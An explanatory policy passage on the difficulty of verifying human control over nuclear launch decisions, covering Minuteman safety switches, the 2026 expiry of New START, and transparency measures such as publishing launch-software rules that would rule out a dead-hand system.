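An inspector could check the switch that the Union of Concerned Scientists described, which keeps a Minuteman missile from igniting until someone visits the silo. But the switch gives assurance only while it is off, and a government could turn it back on after the inspectors left, though repeated visits or sensors would help. On a missile that is ready to fire, the human gate is deeper in the launch equipment, where it is much harder to prove that nothing bypasses it. No inspection could show whether the person at the gate would think before acting.

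Political conditions for arms control are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, provided for on-site inspections, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT review conference later that year ended without an agreed outcome. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear arms control, partly because concern about AI has already brought governments together.

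Governments could begin with measures that need no inspectors. Su and colleagues suggest identifying which features of AI systems rivals find destabilising and agreeing on standards for safety and reliability testing. The Assembly also asks states, in paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23, to report voluntarily on how they put human control into practice. The United States already publishes much of what its Air Force requires of launch software, including the rule that one human action must be enough to withdraw consent. Other nuclear-armed states could publish equivalent rules without disclosing how any device works. Rivals could not confirm that a government followed its rules, but they could see whether those rules prohibited a dead hand.
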